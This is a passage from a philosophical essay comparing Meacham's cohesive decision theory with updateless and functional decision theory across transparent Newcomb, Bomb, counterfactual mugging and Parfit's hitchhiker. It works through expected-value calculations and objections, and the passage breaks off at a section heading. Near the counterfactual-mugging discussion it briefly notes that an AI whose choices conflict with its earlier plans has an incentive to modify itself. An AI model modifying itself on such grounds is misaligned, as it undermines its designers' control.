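The agent will see either the million or an empty box. A plan specifies a choice for each case, so there are four plans. As before, the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent would do if it saw the million.

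| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Value |
|---|---|---|
| takes one box | takes both | 990,010 |
| takes one box | takes one box | 990,000 |
| takes both | takes both | 11,000 |
| takes both | takes one box | 10,010 |

UDT and the evidential version of cohesive theory choose the first plan, and so does the causal version if the agent settles her plan before the predictor examines her. Her response to an empty box changes the expected payoff by only $10, because an agent who would leave the $1,000 sees an empty box only when the predictor makes a mistake. If the predictor were infallible, the first two plans would tie at $1,000,000.

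Meacham notes that the evidential versions of his rules take one box in this kind of case, but he gives this as an example of their counterintuitive consequences. Schwarz says outright in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it is rational to take both boxes whatever they contain. He argues that whether one-boxers do better depends on how we measure success. Among agents who see the same contents, those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. One-boxers do better only if we also count the effect of an agent's dispositions on which contents she gets to see. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent to do well over its whole lifetime would count this effect. But if somebody were out to punish agents who follow functional decision theory, the engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent.

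Updating can also cost an evidential agent money in cases without boxes. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

If an evidential agent hears that she will win, she prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because that bet pays $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, because she then loses only $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 overall in ten games. The causal agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7 overall.

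Meacham points out that an evidential agent who could bind herself beforehand would bind herself to betting on the Yankees. The evidential cohesive agent makes the same bets without binding herself. Always betting on the Yankees is worth 0.70 per game by her initial credences, and always betting on the Red Sox is worth −0.70. She therefore bets on the Yankees even after hearing that she will lose, though she is then certain that a losing bet on the Red Sox would cost her less. Meacham bars from betting anyone whose way of betting would make a truthful announcement impossible.

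### Four candidate standpoints

All these figures use credences from before the agent saw or heard anything, but there is more than one way to choose them. In a footnote, Meacham offers three candidates: the agent's first credences, her ur-prior, and the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. He credits the last to Dennis Whitcomb and says it would make cohesive theory a kind of "ideal observer theory" of prudence. A fourth candidate, from UDT, is the prior that designers write into an algorithm.

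The ur-prior needs the most explanation. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, examines a rule on which an agent does not revise yesterday's credences in the light of today's evidence. Each time, she goes back to her ur-prior *up* and conditions it on all the evidence *E* that she has now:

cr(A) = up(A | E)

The two rules give different credences when people forget. Suppose an agent learns that a fair coin landed heads and later loses this evidence. Ordinary updating leaves her certain of heads, but the ur-prior rule returns her credence in heads to 1/2.

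Philosophers have meant different things by "ur-prior", and Meacham compares three readings:

- **Initial credences.** The ur-prior is the agent's first credence function. This reading has trouble with an immortal who has always existed and so never had a first one.
- **Functional.** An ur-prior is any function that yields the agent's credences at every time when conditioned on her evidence at that time. Several functions may fit.
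- **Evidential standards.** The ur-prior represents something in the agent's present state of mind, such as what she finds plausible apart from any evidence, or what she thinks she should believe given each possible body of evidence.

Meacham finds the evidential standards reading the most promising, provided that an agent with irrational standards uses the closest rational ones. But an agent's standards can change without new evidence, so if cohesive theory adopted this reading, her best strategy could change just because she came to find different things plausible.

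Objective Bayesians think all agents share one ur-prior, and subjective Bayesians disagree. The philosophers Rudolf Carnap, Timothy Williamson and Brian Hedden accept a related thesis, which Meacham calls Evidential Uniqueness: for any total body of evidence, exactly one state of belief is rational. Meacham does not settle the matter here, but he observes that anyone who says a uniquely rational function exists must still say what it is.

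If ur-priors differ, two agents with the same evidence and desires could rightly make different choices when facing the same boxes. In transparent Newcomb, this would take a large disagreement, because leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million is the best plan whenever the beliefs used to judge it put the predictor's accuracy above about 50.03%.

The same question arises about utilities. Read literally, Meacham's first formula uses the agent's initial utilities, which would be those of a newborn, who presumably doesn't care about money. One could instead use the initial utilities of an ideal subject, a theory Meacham jokingly calls "WW(baby)JD?". His second formula uses the agent's current utilities.

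Suppose the agent cared only about money when the predictor examined her, but then learned that the box holding the $1,000 belonged to her grandmother. She now wants that box more than any sum of money. When she sees the million, she should leave her grandmother's box behind if her initial utilities count, and take it if her current ones do. A UDT algorithm whose utility function depends only on money also leaves the box, since nothing it learns can change that function.

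### An agent who starts out knowing

The choice of standpoint matters most for an agent who has always known what is in the boxes. In another footnote, Meacham considers this case, in which the agent's initial credences already reflect the contents. He says that even an evidential agent who can bind herself will then take both boxes and end up poor.

Cohesive theory gives the same verdict if it uses the agent's initial credences. Suppose she is certain from the start that the million is there. Conditioning on a strategy cannot lower a credence of 1, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000 and taking both is worth 1,001,000. If she is certain from the start that the box is empty, taking one box is worth 0 and taking both is worth 1,000.

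Meacham doesn't think the argument from riches applies here. In his view, that argument counts against a rule only when its followers can expect in advance to do better with one act but then choose another. This agent never expects to gain by taking one box.

One might object that the process behind the prediction had a 99.9% chance of success, so dedicated one-boxers can expect more money by the objective chances. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the objection exploits her ignorance. If she does know them, her initial credences violate something like the Principal Principle, which ties credences to known chances, so it is unsurprising that she can expect to do poorly by the chances.

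The dilemma is less convincing if the agent begins life with evidence. In the later paper, Meacham imagines a robot that already has evidence in its memory banks when it is first switched on. Such a robot could know both the predictor's chance of success and what the predictor did, just as someone can know that a coin is fair and also know how it landed. The robot then seems neither ignorant nor mistaken in its credences. But if the predictor studied the blueprints beforehand, robots built to take both boxes will usually know from the start that the million is missing.

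If the robot wakes up knowing that the million is there, then on the initial-credence reading it should take both boxes, because its ur-prior already contains this fact. Meacham's own objection to this reading is that it still gives such a robot the same credences if somebody later deletes the evidence from its memory.

On the functional reading, there may be no single correct ur-prior for evaluating the robot's plan. If the robot is certain of the boxes' contents at every moment of its existence, its credences fit both an ur-prior that assigns those contents probability 1 and one that makes them depend on the robot's strategy. The robot should take both boxes under the first ur-prior and only one under the second.

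The evidential standards reading gives a clearer verdict. Meacham says a rational robot wouldn't have standards that, whatever its evidence, made it certain it was 9 AM, and presumably it wouldn't have standards that made it certain of a box's contents either. If its standards include the predictor's rule and accuracy but not the contents, the plans are worth 990,010 and 11,000 as before, so the robot takes one box.

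Whitcomb's ideal subject doesn't settle which beliefs to use in judging the plan, because the subject is supposed to be in the agent's situation. If that situation includes the inborn knowledge, the subject recommends taking both boxes. Otherwise, the subject recommends taking one.

As in the die game, a UDT algorithm's choice depends on what its designers build into the world programs. The algorithm takes one box if they only store in its memory the fact that the box is full, but it takes both boxes if they write a program that starts with the box full and leaves out how it was filled.

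Meacham's second formula also covers a robot that doesn't remember whether it knew the fact at the start. Let *r* be its credence that it didn't. Leaving the $1,000 is better by $979,010 if the robot started without knowing the fact, and worse by $1,000 if it started out knowing it. So the robot should leave the $1,000 if *r* is above about one in a thousand.

### When the predictor forecasts the act itself

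So far, the predictor has asked what the agent *would* do on seeing the million. A different predictor might fill the box if and only if she expects the agent *will in fact* take one box. MacDermott and colleagues draw a separate graph for a predictor who forecasts the decision itself instead of the decision rule. Some people who argue about transparent Newcomb online seem to have different predictors in mind.

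This predictor poses a problem because the agent's act may depend on what she sees. Suppose she would one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty, which was the best plan with the original predictor. If the predictor forecasts one-boxing and fills the box, she one-boxes. If it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, she two-boxes. Either forecast would come true, so the predictor can choose between them, and the rule doesn't determine which it makes.

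Meacham noticed this about his own version of the case. He assumes that the predictor is "stingy" and gives such people nothing. He also excludes agents who would falsify either forecast, which leaves three plans. Suppose the predictor follows her rule 99% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The table also shows a generous predictor, who fills the box whenever either forecast would come true.

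| Plan | Stingy predictor | Generous predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One box whatever she sees | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| One box if full, both if empty | 10,990 | 990,010 |
| Both boxes whatever she sees | 11,000 | 11,000 |

With the stingy predictor, the best plan is to take one box whatever the agent sees. Under UDT and the evidential version of cohesive theory, an agent who sees an empty box therefore takes only that box and gets nothing, when taking both would have given her $1,000. Since Meacham's predictor is stingy, his remark that the evidential versions take one box seems to commit them to doing so even when the box is empty.

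This can happen even if the predictor sometimes fills the box for agents with the middle plan. If she does so with probability *π*, the plan is worth 1,000,000*π* + 1,000(1 − *π*), which is more than 990,000 only if *π* is above about 0.99. If she tosses a coin to decide, the plan is worth only 500,500, and the agent should still be willing to take an empty box.

Taking only the empty box is harder to accept than taking a visible million and leaving the $1,000, because the agent gets nothing. Her plan would have earned her the million only in the 99% of cases in which she saw a full box.

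### The bomb

William MacAskill pressed this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case in which the agent's life is at stake.

In Bomb, the agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left is free, but she can see a live bomb in Left that will kill her if she takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take Right on seeing it. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases.

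*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* uses a version in which the agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again. She therefore gains nothing by keeping up a reputation or practicing a useful habit, but functional decision theory still has her take Left.

Suppose the agent values her life at $10 million and takes Left for free whenever it holds no bomb. If she plans to take Left even when she sees a bomb, she will see one only when the predictor errs, so her expected loss is $10,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴, far less than a trillionth of a cent. If she plans to take Right when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly see one and pay $100. The plan to take Left is better unless she values her life at more than about 10²⁶ dollars.

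UDT therefore takes Left if its prior doesn't already include the bomb. Meacham's paper predates MacAskill's case, but the evidential version of his rule also recommends Left if the ur-prior leaves open whether there is a bomb. If the rule uses the agent's first credences instead, an agent whose first credences already included the bomb would take Right. A causal cohesive agent would also take Right if we read her strategy literally, as a set of acts that can't affect the past.

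MacAskill thinks the case violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows which state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy it. Leaving the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb also violates the principle, since that agent is just as certain of her payoffs. Someone who accepts one-boxing there has already rejected the principle, but rejecting it has much worse consequences in Bomb.

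*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies to MacAskill. A common defense of the theory is that we should judge a plan by the probabilities that define the problem, including the predictor's error rate. On this view, pointing to the unlucky agent who sees the bomb is like criticizing a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. But this agent can still take Right after seeing the bomb, while a gambler can't take back a bet she has already placed.

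Other defenders deny that she gives up a guaranteed payoff. They argue that if the predictor is accurate, nobody takes Left with a bomb in it, so "I take Left and die" is not a real possibility. An agent who imagines taking Left should imagine that the predictor foresaw it and put no bomb there. She should imagine an explosion only if the predictor has erred, and she should weigh that possibility by its tiny prior probability. The critic can reply that anyone about to take Left with the bomb in front of her knows that the predictor has erred.

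A third defense applies if the predictor works by simulating the agent looking at a bomb. The agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she would take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, because the real agent would hardly ever see a bomb. By taking Left, she then saves the real agent $100.

This works if she cares about the real agent's money. If she cares only about herself, whichever one she is, she can reason that taking Left makes no difference to her if she is simulated and kills her if she is real, so she takes Right. As with the selfish copies, UDT does not allow for this kind of selfishness, though that matters less to designers who can choose an algorithm's values.

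Some people object that, for any decision theory, one can invent a case in which a predictor punishes its followers. They think we should judge a theory by how it does across a broad class of fair problems. Critics answer that nothing in Bomb forces the agent to take Left. They also use the argument from riches against her, asking why she is dead if she is so rational.

How strange the case seems depends heavily on its numbers. Suppose a life is worth $10 million. If the predictor erred 1% of the time, the plan to take Left would cost an average of $100,000, and UDT would take Right. UDT takes Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 predictions.

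It is also hard to see how the agent could *know* that the error rate is so low. Suppose her ur-prior gives one chance in a billion billion that somebody would put a bomb in the box regardless and tell her the same story. If she knows that she would take Left, seeing the bomb should make her about 99.9999% sure that the story is false, because a hoax was a million times more likely than an error. But this doesn't rescue the theory, because the plan to take Left remains best until the prior chance of a hoax reaches about one in 100,000. On the theory, she should therefore still take Left, even though she is almost certain there was no accurate predictor.

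### How much the prior should already contain

Updateless theories give clear verdicts in these cases partly because the person who describes the case also supplies the prior, which nobody does outside thought experiments. Defenders of updateless theories have returned to this problem since 2025. One approach treats a decision problem as a procedure that may consult the agent several times, each time with different beliefs, and then pays her. The predictor in transparent Newcomb, for example, consults the agent about a full box whether or not she will ever see one. When we put different kinds of agents into such a problem and compare their payoffs, one-boxers earn the most on average.

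The test raises a difficulty for UDT because an agent facing a decision problem is given her current beliefs, but not what she would have believed without her evidence. An ordinary evidential agent can choose from her current beliefs alone, whereas a UDT agent must supply her own prior. UDT therefore describes the best agent for each such problem, but not a single agent who is best in all of them. One suggested remedy is to include the prior among the agent's present beliefs, alongside her updated credences. She would then need to remember it or work it out, as in Meacham's second formula.

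Another suggestion is that the prior should contain only what the agent and the predictor both knew about each other. In transparent Newcomb, they would both know the rule, the sums of money and the predictor's accuracy, but not the contents of the box, since the predictor had not yet filled it. The agent would then take one box, even if she was born knowing the contents. On this suggestion, how much the prior should leave out depends on the predictor, so an agent who deals with two predictors may need a different prior for each.

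*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* might suggest a different limit. If an agent who leaves the $1,000 is cooperating with her past self, her standpoint should presumably include what that past self knew. This fits an agent who heard about the boxes a week before the predictor examined her. It gives an agent less reason to take Left in Bomb if the predictor placed the bomb before she was born, because she has no past self who could have benefited.

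A compromise divides the possible worlds into groups and rejects a plan only if some other plan does at least as well in every group and better in one. With a single group containing every world, this is ordinary UDT, and the agent in Bomb takes Left. If the worlds where the predictor is right form one group and those where she errs form another, taking Left is $100 better in the first and taking Right saves the agent's life in the second, so the standard permits either. Choosing between them then requires deciding how much each group matters, and an agent who can see a bomb has an obvious reason to care more about the worlds that contain one.

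## Counterfactual mugging: paying for an outcome that did not occur

In counterfactual mugging, a coin has landed tails and the predictor asks the agent for $100. She could have received $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, so she gets nothing for paying. By contrast, an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb still receives the million. Under updateless decision theory, she should pay, and the evidential version of cohesive theory gives the same verdict. Dai made this the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Meacham never discusses it, so the cohesive verdicts below are derived from his formulas.

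### Dai's program

Dai's program swaps the two sides of the coin, so it asks the AI to pay on heads and may reward it on tails. The AI starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs the AI's algorithm *S* on the input "heads" and deducts $100 if *S* returns "give $100". If it lands tails, the program runs a prediction routine instead of *S*. The routine works out what *S* would return on "heads", and the program adds $10,000 if the answer is "give $100".

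If the routine is always right, giving leaves the AI with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so giving is better by $4,950 on average. *S* has only one input to respond to here, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 agree.

The input "heads" shows that the coin did not land tails, but *S* still counts the tails branch because its output affects what happens there. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) describes the agent as not noticing which of the two universes she is in. This puzzled a reader, because the post had said that an agent should think of herself as all her copies at once *until she learns which one she is*, and this agent has already learned that. cousin_it replied that two places still depend logically on her current state.

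UDT pays if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time about givers and refusers alike. Dai says only that giving must make the routine more likely to answer "give $100" by a large enough margin. With these sums, the margin is one percentage point, because giving costs $100 in one branch and must raise the chance of $10,000 in the other, equally weighted branch by enough to make up for that. A predictor who is right exactly 50.5% of the time predicts "give" for 50.5% of givers and 49.5% of refusers, a difference of one point.

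A predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading, though. If 60% of people would pay, a predictor who says "would pay" about everyone is right 60% of the time. But refusers then get the $10,000 as often as payers do, so a UDT agent refuses to pay.

Dai also assumes that utility equals dollars. An AI whose utility was the logarithm of its balance would never give, because giving would leave it with zero dollars on heads, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

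### The cohesive verdict

From here on, the agent is asked to pay if the coin lands tails, as in Nesov's original. Suppose she initially believes that the coin is fair and the predictor infallible, and that her strategy is no evidence about how the coin will land. The evidential version of Meacham's first formula then gives the usual 4,950 for a strategy of paying and 0 for refusing. After the toss, she faces a decision problem in which her credence in tails is 1. The best strategy assigns "pay" to that problem, so she pays.

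This calculation depends on what it means to follow a strategy. If the coin lands heads, nobody asks her for money, so in one sense she follows both strategies. If *CS* were only about the acts she actually performs, conditioning on it would give her no information about whether she gets the reward on heads. It would also distort her credence about the coin by ruling out some tails worlds but no heads worlds. If she initially considered herself equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, the strategy of paying would then be worth 3,300 and the strategy of refusing 3,333.

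The figure of 4,950 holds only if *CS* covers what she *would* do if asked. That seems to be the better reading, since Meacham's strategies assign acts even to problems the agent never faces, and he describes his predictors as responding to people's dispositions.

On this reading, the rule requires paying even if the reward was always unlikely. Let *h* be the initial credence that the coin will land heads. With an infallible predictor, paying is the better strategy if 10,000*h* is greater than 100(1 − *h*), that is, if *h* is above about 0.99%. If the coin had a 5% chance of landing heads, paying would be worth 500 − 95 = 405. With a less reliable predictor, the chance of heads must be higher. At a 10% chance of heads, paying is better only if the predictor's accuracy is above 54.5%, compared with 50.5% for a fair coin.

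Under this rule, with a fair coin and an infallible predictor, she should pay any requested sum below $10,000 on tails. She should pay even $9,999, with no prospect of getting any of it back, because the strategy's expected value before the toss was 50 cents.

### A predictor who rewards refusal

The agent's initial credence that she would ever meet this predictor was presumably tiny. This alone doesn't remove the advantage of paying, which would still be about $0.000005 if the credence was one in a billion. But it does matter whether some other predictor, just as unlikely, rewards the opposite choice.

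A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces a predictor called No-mega, which asks for nothing and tosses no coin. It works out whether the agent would have paid the ordinary predictor if she had never met No-mega, and gives her $10,000 if she would have refused.

Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and let *p* be her initial credence that it will be No-mega. The plan to pay is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) and the plan to refuse is worth 10,000*p*, so she should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. A commenter who did the same calculation with a reward of 10 and a price of 1 got a limit of 9/29, or about 31%, and concluded that the usual explanations of why UDT agents pay are incomplete.

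If the agent still counts the worlds where the coin landed heads, she should also count the worlds where she met No-mega instead of the ordinary predictor. She can dismiss No-mega by updating on having met the ordinary predictor, but then she should also update on the coin having landed tails.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would have no reason to take No-mega into account unless he knew about it. Another commenter pointed out that No-mega has an opposite, which gives money to people who *would* pay. If the two are equally likely and give the same reward, they cancel out, leaving only the ordinary predictor to consider. The commenter added that meeting the ordinary predictor alone should have a much higher prior probability than meeting it while No-mega is also watching.

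An ur-prior contains no evidence about which predictors exist, so the answer depends on what seems plausible without any. If the ur-prior gives the ordinary predictor and No-mega equal probability and leaves out No-mega's opposite, refusing is worth 5,000 and paying is worth 2,475, so the evidential cohesive agent refuses. In the general version of UDT that cousin_it describes, the weights come from the Solomonoff prior, which favors worlds that short computer programs can generate. Each extra bit of program roughly halves a world's weight. If No-mega's world needs one more bit than the ordinary predictor's, *p* is 1/3 and she should still refuse, though only by a small margin. If it needs two more, *p* is 1/5 and she should pay.

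cousin_it also notes that UDT can run on any prior, including a small one made for a toy problem. Dai's program is such a problem. It contains one predictor, so the verdict is clear. Meacham's ur-prior has to cover everything, and nobody has worked out what it implies about strange predictors.

### When the causal version pays

On a literal reading of the causal version, a strategy can't affect anything that happens before the acts it prescribes, so the agent refuses. Paying costs her $100 in the tails worlds and changes nothing in the heads worlds, where she never acts. The strategy of paying is therefore worth $50 less in expectation than refusing.

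If she settles her plan at the initial time instead, whether she pays depends on when the predictor examines her. Nesov's predictor can work out her response after the coin has landed. Even if her initial credences date from infancy, her plan comes before the prediction and can influence it, so she pays, because paying is worth 4,950. If the predictor relies on a file compiled before she was born, she refuses.

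In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) roughly summarize cohesive theory as the view that an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone had made any predictions. On that summary, an agent following the causal version would always pay. But a predictor may make a prediction before the agent's life begins, and then no time is both at the beginning of her life and before any predictions.

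MacDermott and colleagues argue that, to act as she would ideally have precommitted, an agent must both choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and stop conditioning on what she has observed. Counterfactual mugging shows why a causal agent needs both. Paying is worth −100 if she chooses a rule but takes tails as given, and −50 if she ignores the result of the toss but chooses only her act. Refusing is worth 0 in both cases. Paying is better than refusing only if she chooses a rule and also ignores the result.

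### From the best plan to the rational act

The case for paying can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Before the toss, the plan to pay was worth $4,950 more than the plan to refuse.
2. If the agent had known about the offer then and could have bound herself, she should have bound herself to pay.
3. She should now do what she should have bound herself to do, even though she never did so.

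It follows that she should pay.

Once we settle the prior, the first premise is just arithmetic. The second is not very controversial either. *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both evidential and causal agents would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov describes how an agent who knew about the deal in advance could bind herself by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if she ever refused the predictor. After tails, she would have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so she should pay under any theory. The actual agent signed nothing, so she loses nothing by refusing. A signed contract gives her a reason to pay because it changes her payoffs, but it is not obvious that a contract she merely would have signed gives her any reason.

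*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related doubt. It calls UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but says it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. In Nesov's story, the agent had not heard of the offer beforehand. If the agent chooses from the standpoint of an ur-prior, there may never have been an earlier self.

One commenter under Nesov's post defends the third premise by imagining the predictor telling an agent after *heads* that she would have had $10,000 if she were the kind of person who pays. She would surely wish she were that kind of person. Before the toss, when both outcomes are equally likely, she should therefore want to be that kind of person, and such a person pays when asked. But an agent who sees tails can equally wish she were the kind who refuses. The commenter's argument is good advice for someone who hasn't yet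 seen the coin, so it restates the second premise.

Another commenter offers a more familiar story. A company sells $100 lottery tickets to win $10,000, and when its van reaches your house, only two tickets are left, one of them the winner. You are out, so your neighbor Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Several people agreed that you owe him the money. But they may feel obliged to pay Bob for reasons that don't apply to a stranger they will never see again, since Bob is a friend and they might want him to do the same another time. The story also lacks the condition that Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

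A card game in *Embedded Agency* supports the premise better, because it needs no supernatural predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to another player who understands how she thinks. He then states his credence that the card is high, and she loses $100 times the square of that credence. If her card is low, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $100 on every high card and $50 on average. If she never shows her card, his credence stays at 1/2 and she loses $25 each time.

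If Alice holds a low card and keeps it hidden, she gives up $25 for the sake of what would have happened with a high card. Many people would find that sensible, even though the structure is the same as in counterfactual mugging. But most real card players expect to play again, which gives them a separate reason to keep their cards hidden.

Some defenders of paying use a symmetrical version of the mugging. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $100, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands, and someone who would refuse in both gets nothing, so the objection that payers are worse off in the actual world does not apply here. But an ordinary evidential agent may also pay, if she takes her own payment as evidence that she would have paid had the coin landed the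 other way. Asking for $200 on one side could weaken that evidence. The symmetrical case shows that payers are certain to do better in some games, but Nesov's version is not one of those games.

In the 2024 discussion where he compared cohesive theory with UDT, Kollin said he had not seen a good argument that paying is rational. He also separated three questions that he expected to have different answers: whether updatelessness is compelling as a standard of rationality, whether we should build updateless AIs, and whether some agents will commit to being updateless. Dai considered the mugging an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer, but was more certain that we should build AIs that pay.

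That view is easier to defend. It doesn't need the third premise, because an AI's designers really do choose its plan before the coin is tossed. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* makes this point: the algorithm does what its creator would want, and "give $100" was the output with the highest expected utility when the creator wrote the code. *Updateless Decision Theory* adds a practical reason, warning that an AI whose choices conflict with its earlier plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

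However, a causal agent that modifies itself would not necessarily become one that pays Nesov's predictor. It gains by making itself pay on coins that have not yet been tossed, but gains nothing by paying on a coin it already knows has landed tails.

### Following one's current credences

Counterfactual mugging is an excellent example for those who objected to Meacham that an agent should follow her current credences. The agent knows that the coin landed tails, and paying looks better only from a standpoint that excludes this knowledge.

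Meacham replied that the complaint begs the question if "reasonable" means maximizing ordinary expected utility. That works against someone who assumes the ordinary theory, but a critic of paying can assume much less. The agent is certain what each act will bring her, and refusing leaves her $100 better off. She doesn't need to average over outcomes to see this, so the critic can appeal to MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs alone. Meacham could call that question-begging too, since his rule denies the principle. But by the same standard, the third premise above begs the question against the critic.

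The reply therefore shows that the complaint does not refute the rule, but it favors neither side. To support the rule further, Meacham has to appeal to how intuitive its verdicts are, and its verdict in this case is unintuitive. Even Nesov, who devised the case, says that paying seems absurd from the agent's position after the toss. Counterfactual mugging is a reason to prefer the ordinary theory, although Eve's expulsion from Eden favors cohesive theory. A supporter of the rule can reasonably accept this disadvantage if its other verdicts are good enough, but the charge of begging the question does not remove it.

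### Caring about the outcome one is in

Dai has a different explanation of why paying seems wrong. Humans appear to have indexical values, meaning that they care especially about themselves, here and now, whereas a UDT algorithm cannot start to care more about the tails branch when it finds itself there. In the 2024 discussion, Dai called this an implicit and not totally intentional assumption of UDT, and said it was unclear how to remove it without losing the theory's attractive properties.

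In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai describes two kinds of selfish agent that would refuse to pay. The first values only what it perceives, like AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent. In the comments, Dai simplifies AIXI to an agent with two possible environments, one for each side of the coin. Once it hears "tails", it assigns zero probability to the heads environment, so paying can only lose it money. The second is the variant of UDT whose utility function changes with each observation. When it sees tails, it stops caring about its counterpart who saw heads. Neither agent is stable, because before the toss each would prefer to become an agent who pays.

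Meacham's first formula also leaves out indexical values, at least those the agent acquires by looking at the coin, because it uses her initial utilities. His second formula uses her current utilities, so it can represent Dai's changing agent. After seeing tails, this agent no longer thinks a heads world is better for containing her $10,000. By her initial credences and current utilities, paying is worth 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50, and refusing is worth 0. She therefore refuses under the second formula, although she would still pay under the first.

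Most people who see tails probably don't change in this way. They know the coin didn't land heads, but they still think it would have been better if it had and they had won $10,000. Meacham defines a utility as the extent to which an agent values a possibility obtaining, so their utilities haven't changed. They should then pay according to both formulas. Under the second formula, an agent's refusal would have to come from her values, whereas in the ordinary theory her new credences are enough to make her refuse.

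The two explanations of refusal are hard to tell apart by looking at the agent's choices. Expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, so an agent who gives the heads worlds no credence behaves just like one who gives them credence but doesn't care what happens in them. Some critics of paying therefore ask why not caring about the heads worlds should be less legitimate than other values. Defenders of paying compare it to discounting the future so steeply that one's plans keep changing. They argue that the agent's earlier and later selves want different things, and that a rational agent would find a way to settle the conflict. The comparison explains why she would want to settle it before the toss, but it gives her less reason to keep to the settlement once she knows how the coin landed.

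The compromise that sorts possible worlds into groups allows both paying and refusing. If heads worlds form one group and tails worlds another, the plan to pay does $10,000 better in the heads group and $100 worse in the tails group, so neither plan is better in both.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers what people with indexical values should do about them. They could freeze their current values so that later observations don't change them. They could treat the changes from earlier observations as mistakes and undo them, but someone who went back to before the first observation would no longer be selfish. Or they could keep their current decision theory, perhaps because they value not having a very alien one. Dai does not choose between these options. In the 2024 discussion, Dai was also unsure whether indexical values have any philosophical justification, and thought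 they were probably irrelevant or undesirable in AIs.

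## Parfit's hitchhiker: being read before acting

Parfit's hitchhiker pays for a ride she has already had, whereas the agent in counterfactual mugging pays for a reward she never gets. Yudkowsky and Soares think that many people's intuitions favor paying the driver. But as in counterfactual mugging, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying the $1,000, because she is already in the city and the driver can't take the ride back.

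### The verdicts in the city

Let death in the desert be worth 0. The driver takes 99% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who wouldn't, so the two plans are worth:

- **Pay:** 0.99 × (1,000,000 − 1,000) = 989,010
- **Refuse:** 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

Meacham does not discuss this case, but under the evidential version of his rule, the hitchhiker should pay if her initial credences match these percentages. In counterfactual mugging, the verdict to pay depended on *CS* covering what the agent *would* do in a situation she might never reach. The hitchhiker should pay even if *CS* covers only the acts she actually performs, so that someone who dies in the desert counts as following both strategies. On this narrower reading, if she initially thought she was equally likely to be a payer or a refuser, paying would be worth about 496,990 and refusing about 9,901.

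UDT gives the same verdict if the driver's forecast depends on what the algorithm *S* would return in the city. In one world program, with a weight of 0.99, the hitchhiker gets the ride if *S* would return "pay". In another, with a weight of 0.01, she gets it if *S* would return "refuse". Paying is again worth 989,010 and refusing is worth 10,000.

A driver who reads faces doesn't run *S*, but the passenger does something close to it when she asks herself whether she will pay, and her face shows the answer. A passenger who sincerely but wrongly believed that she would pay could therefore pass a lie detector and then keep her money. She would average $990,000, which is $990 more than if she paid. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by assuming that the agents are smart enough to know what they would do. In Arbital's version, the driver also asks the passenger whether she has really thought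 it through and whether she expects to think differently in the city.

With these payoffs, the plan to pay is better as long as the driver's predictions are more than about 50.03% accurate. For example, if the driver took 60% of payers and 55% of refusers, the plan to pay would be worth 599,400 and the plan to refuse 550,000.

### When the causal version pays

The causal version of cohesive theory also has her pay if she settles her plan at the initial time. Even if she settled it in infancy, she did so before the driver reads her in the desert, so the plan can influence what the driver sees. The same agent would take both boxes if a predictor had acted before her birth. If we instead interpret her strategy literally, as a set of acts, she refuses to pay, because paying comes after the ride and can't affect it.

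An ur-prior has no date, but Greene considers an agent who asks how likely she is, given no evidence, to be located before the prediction. Let *b* be that probability. Planning to pay gains her $979,010 if the driver has yet to read her and costs her at most $1,000 otherwise, so she should pay if *b* is above about one in a thousand. If she spreads her credence evenly over an 80-year life and the driver reads her at 30, *b* is 37.5%, so she pays.

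Greene doubts that such credences can be specified, and objects that even if they could, the verdict would depend on irrelevant details. For example, if an equally accurate driver had read the hitchhiker in her first two weeks of life, she wouldn't pay him, even though people who would pay would still do far better than those who wouldn't.

### What her arrival tells her

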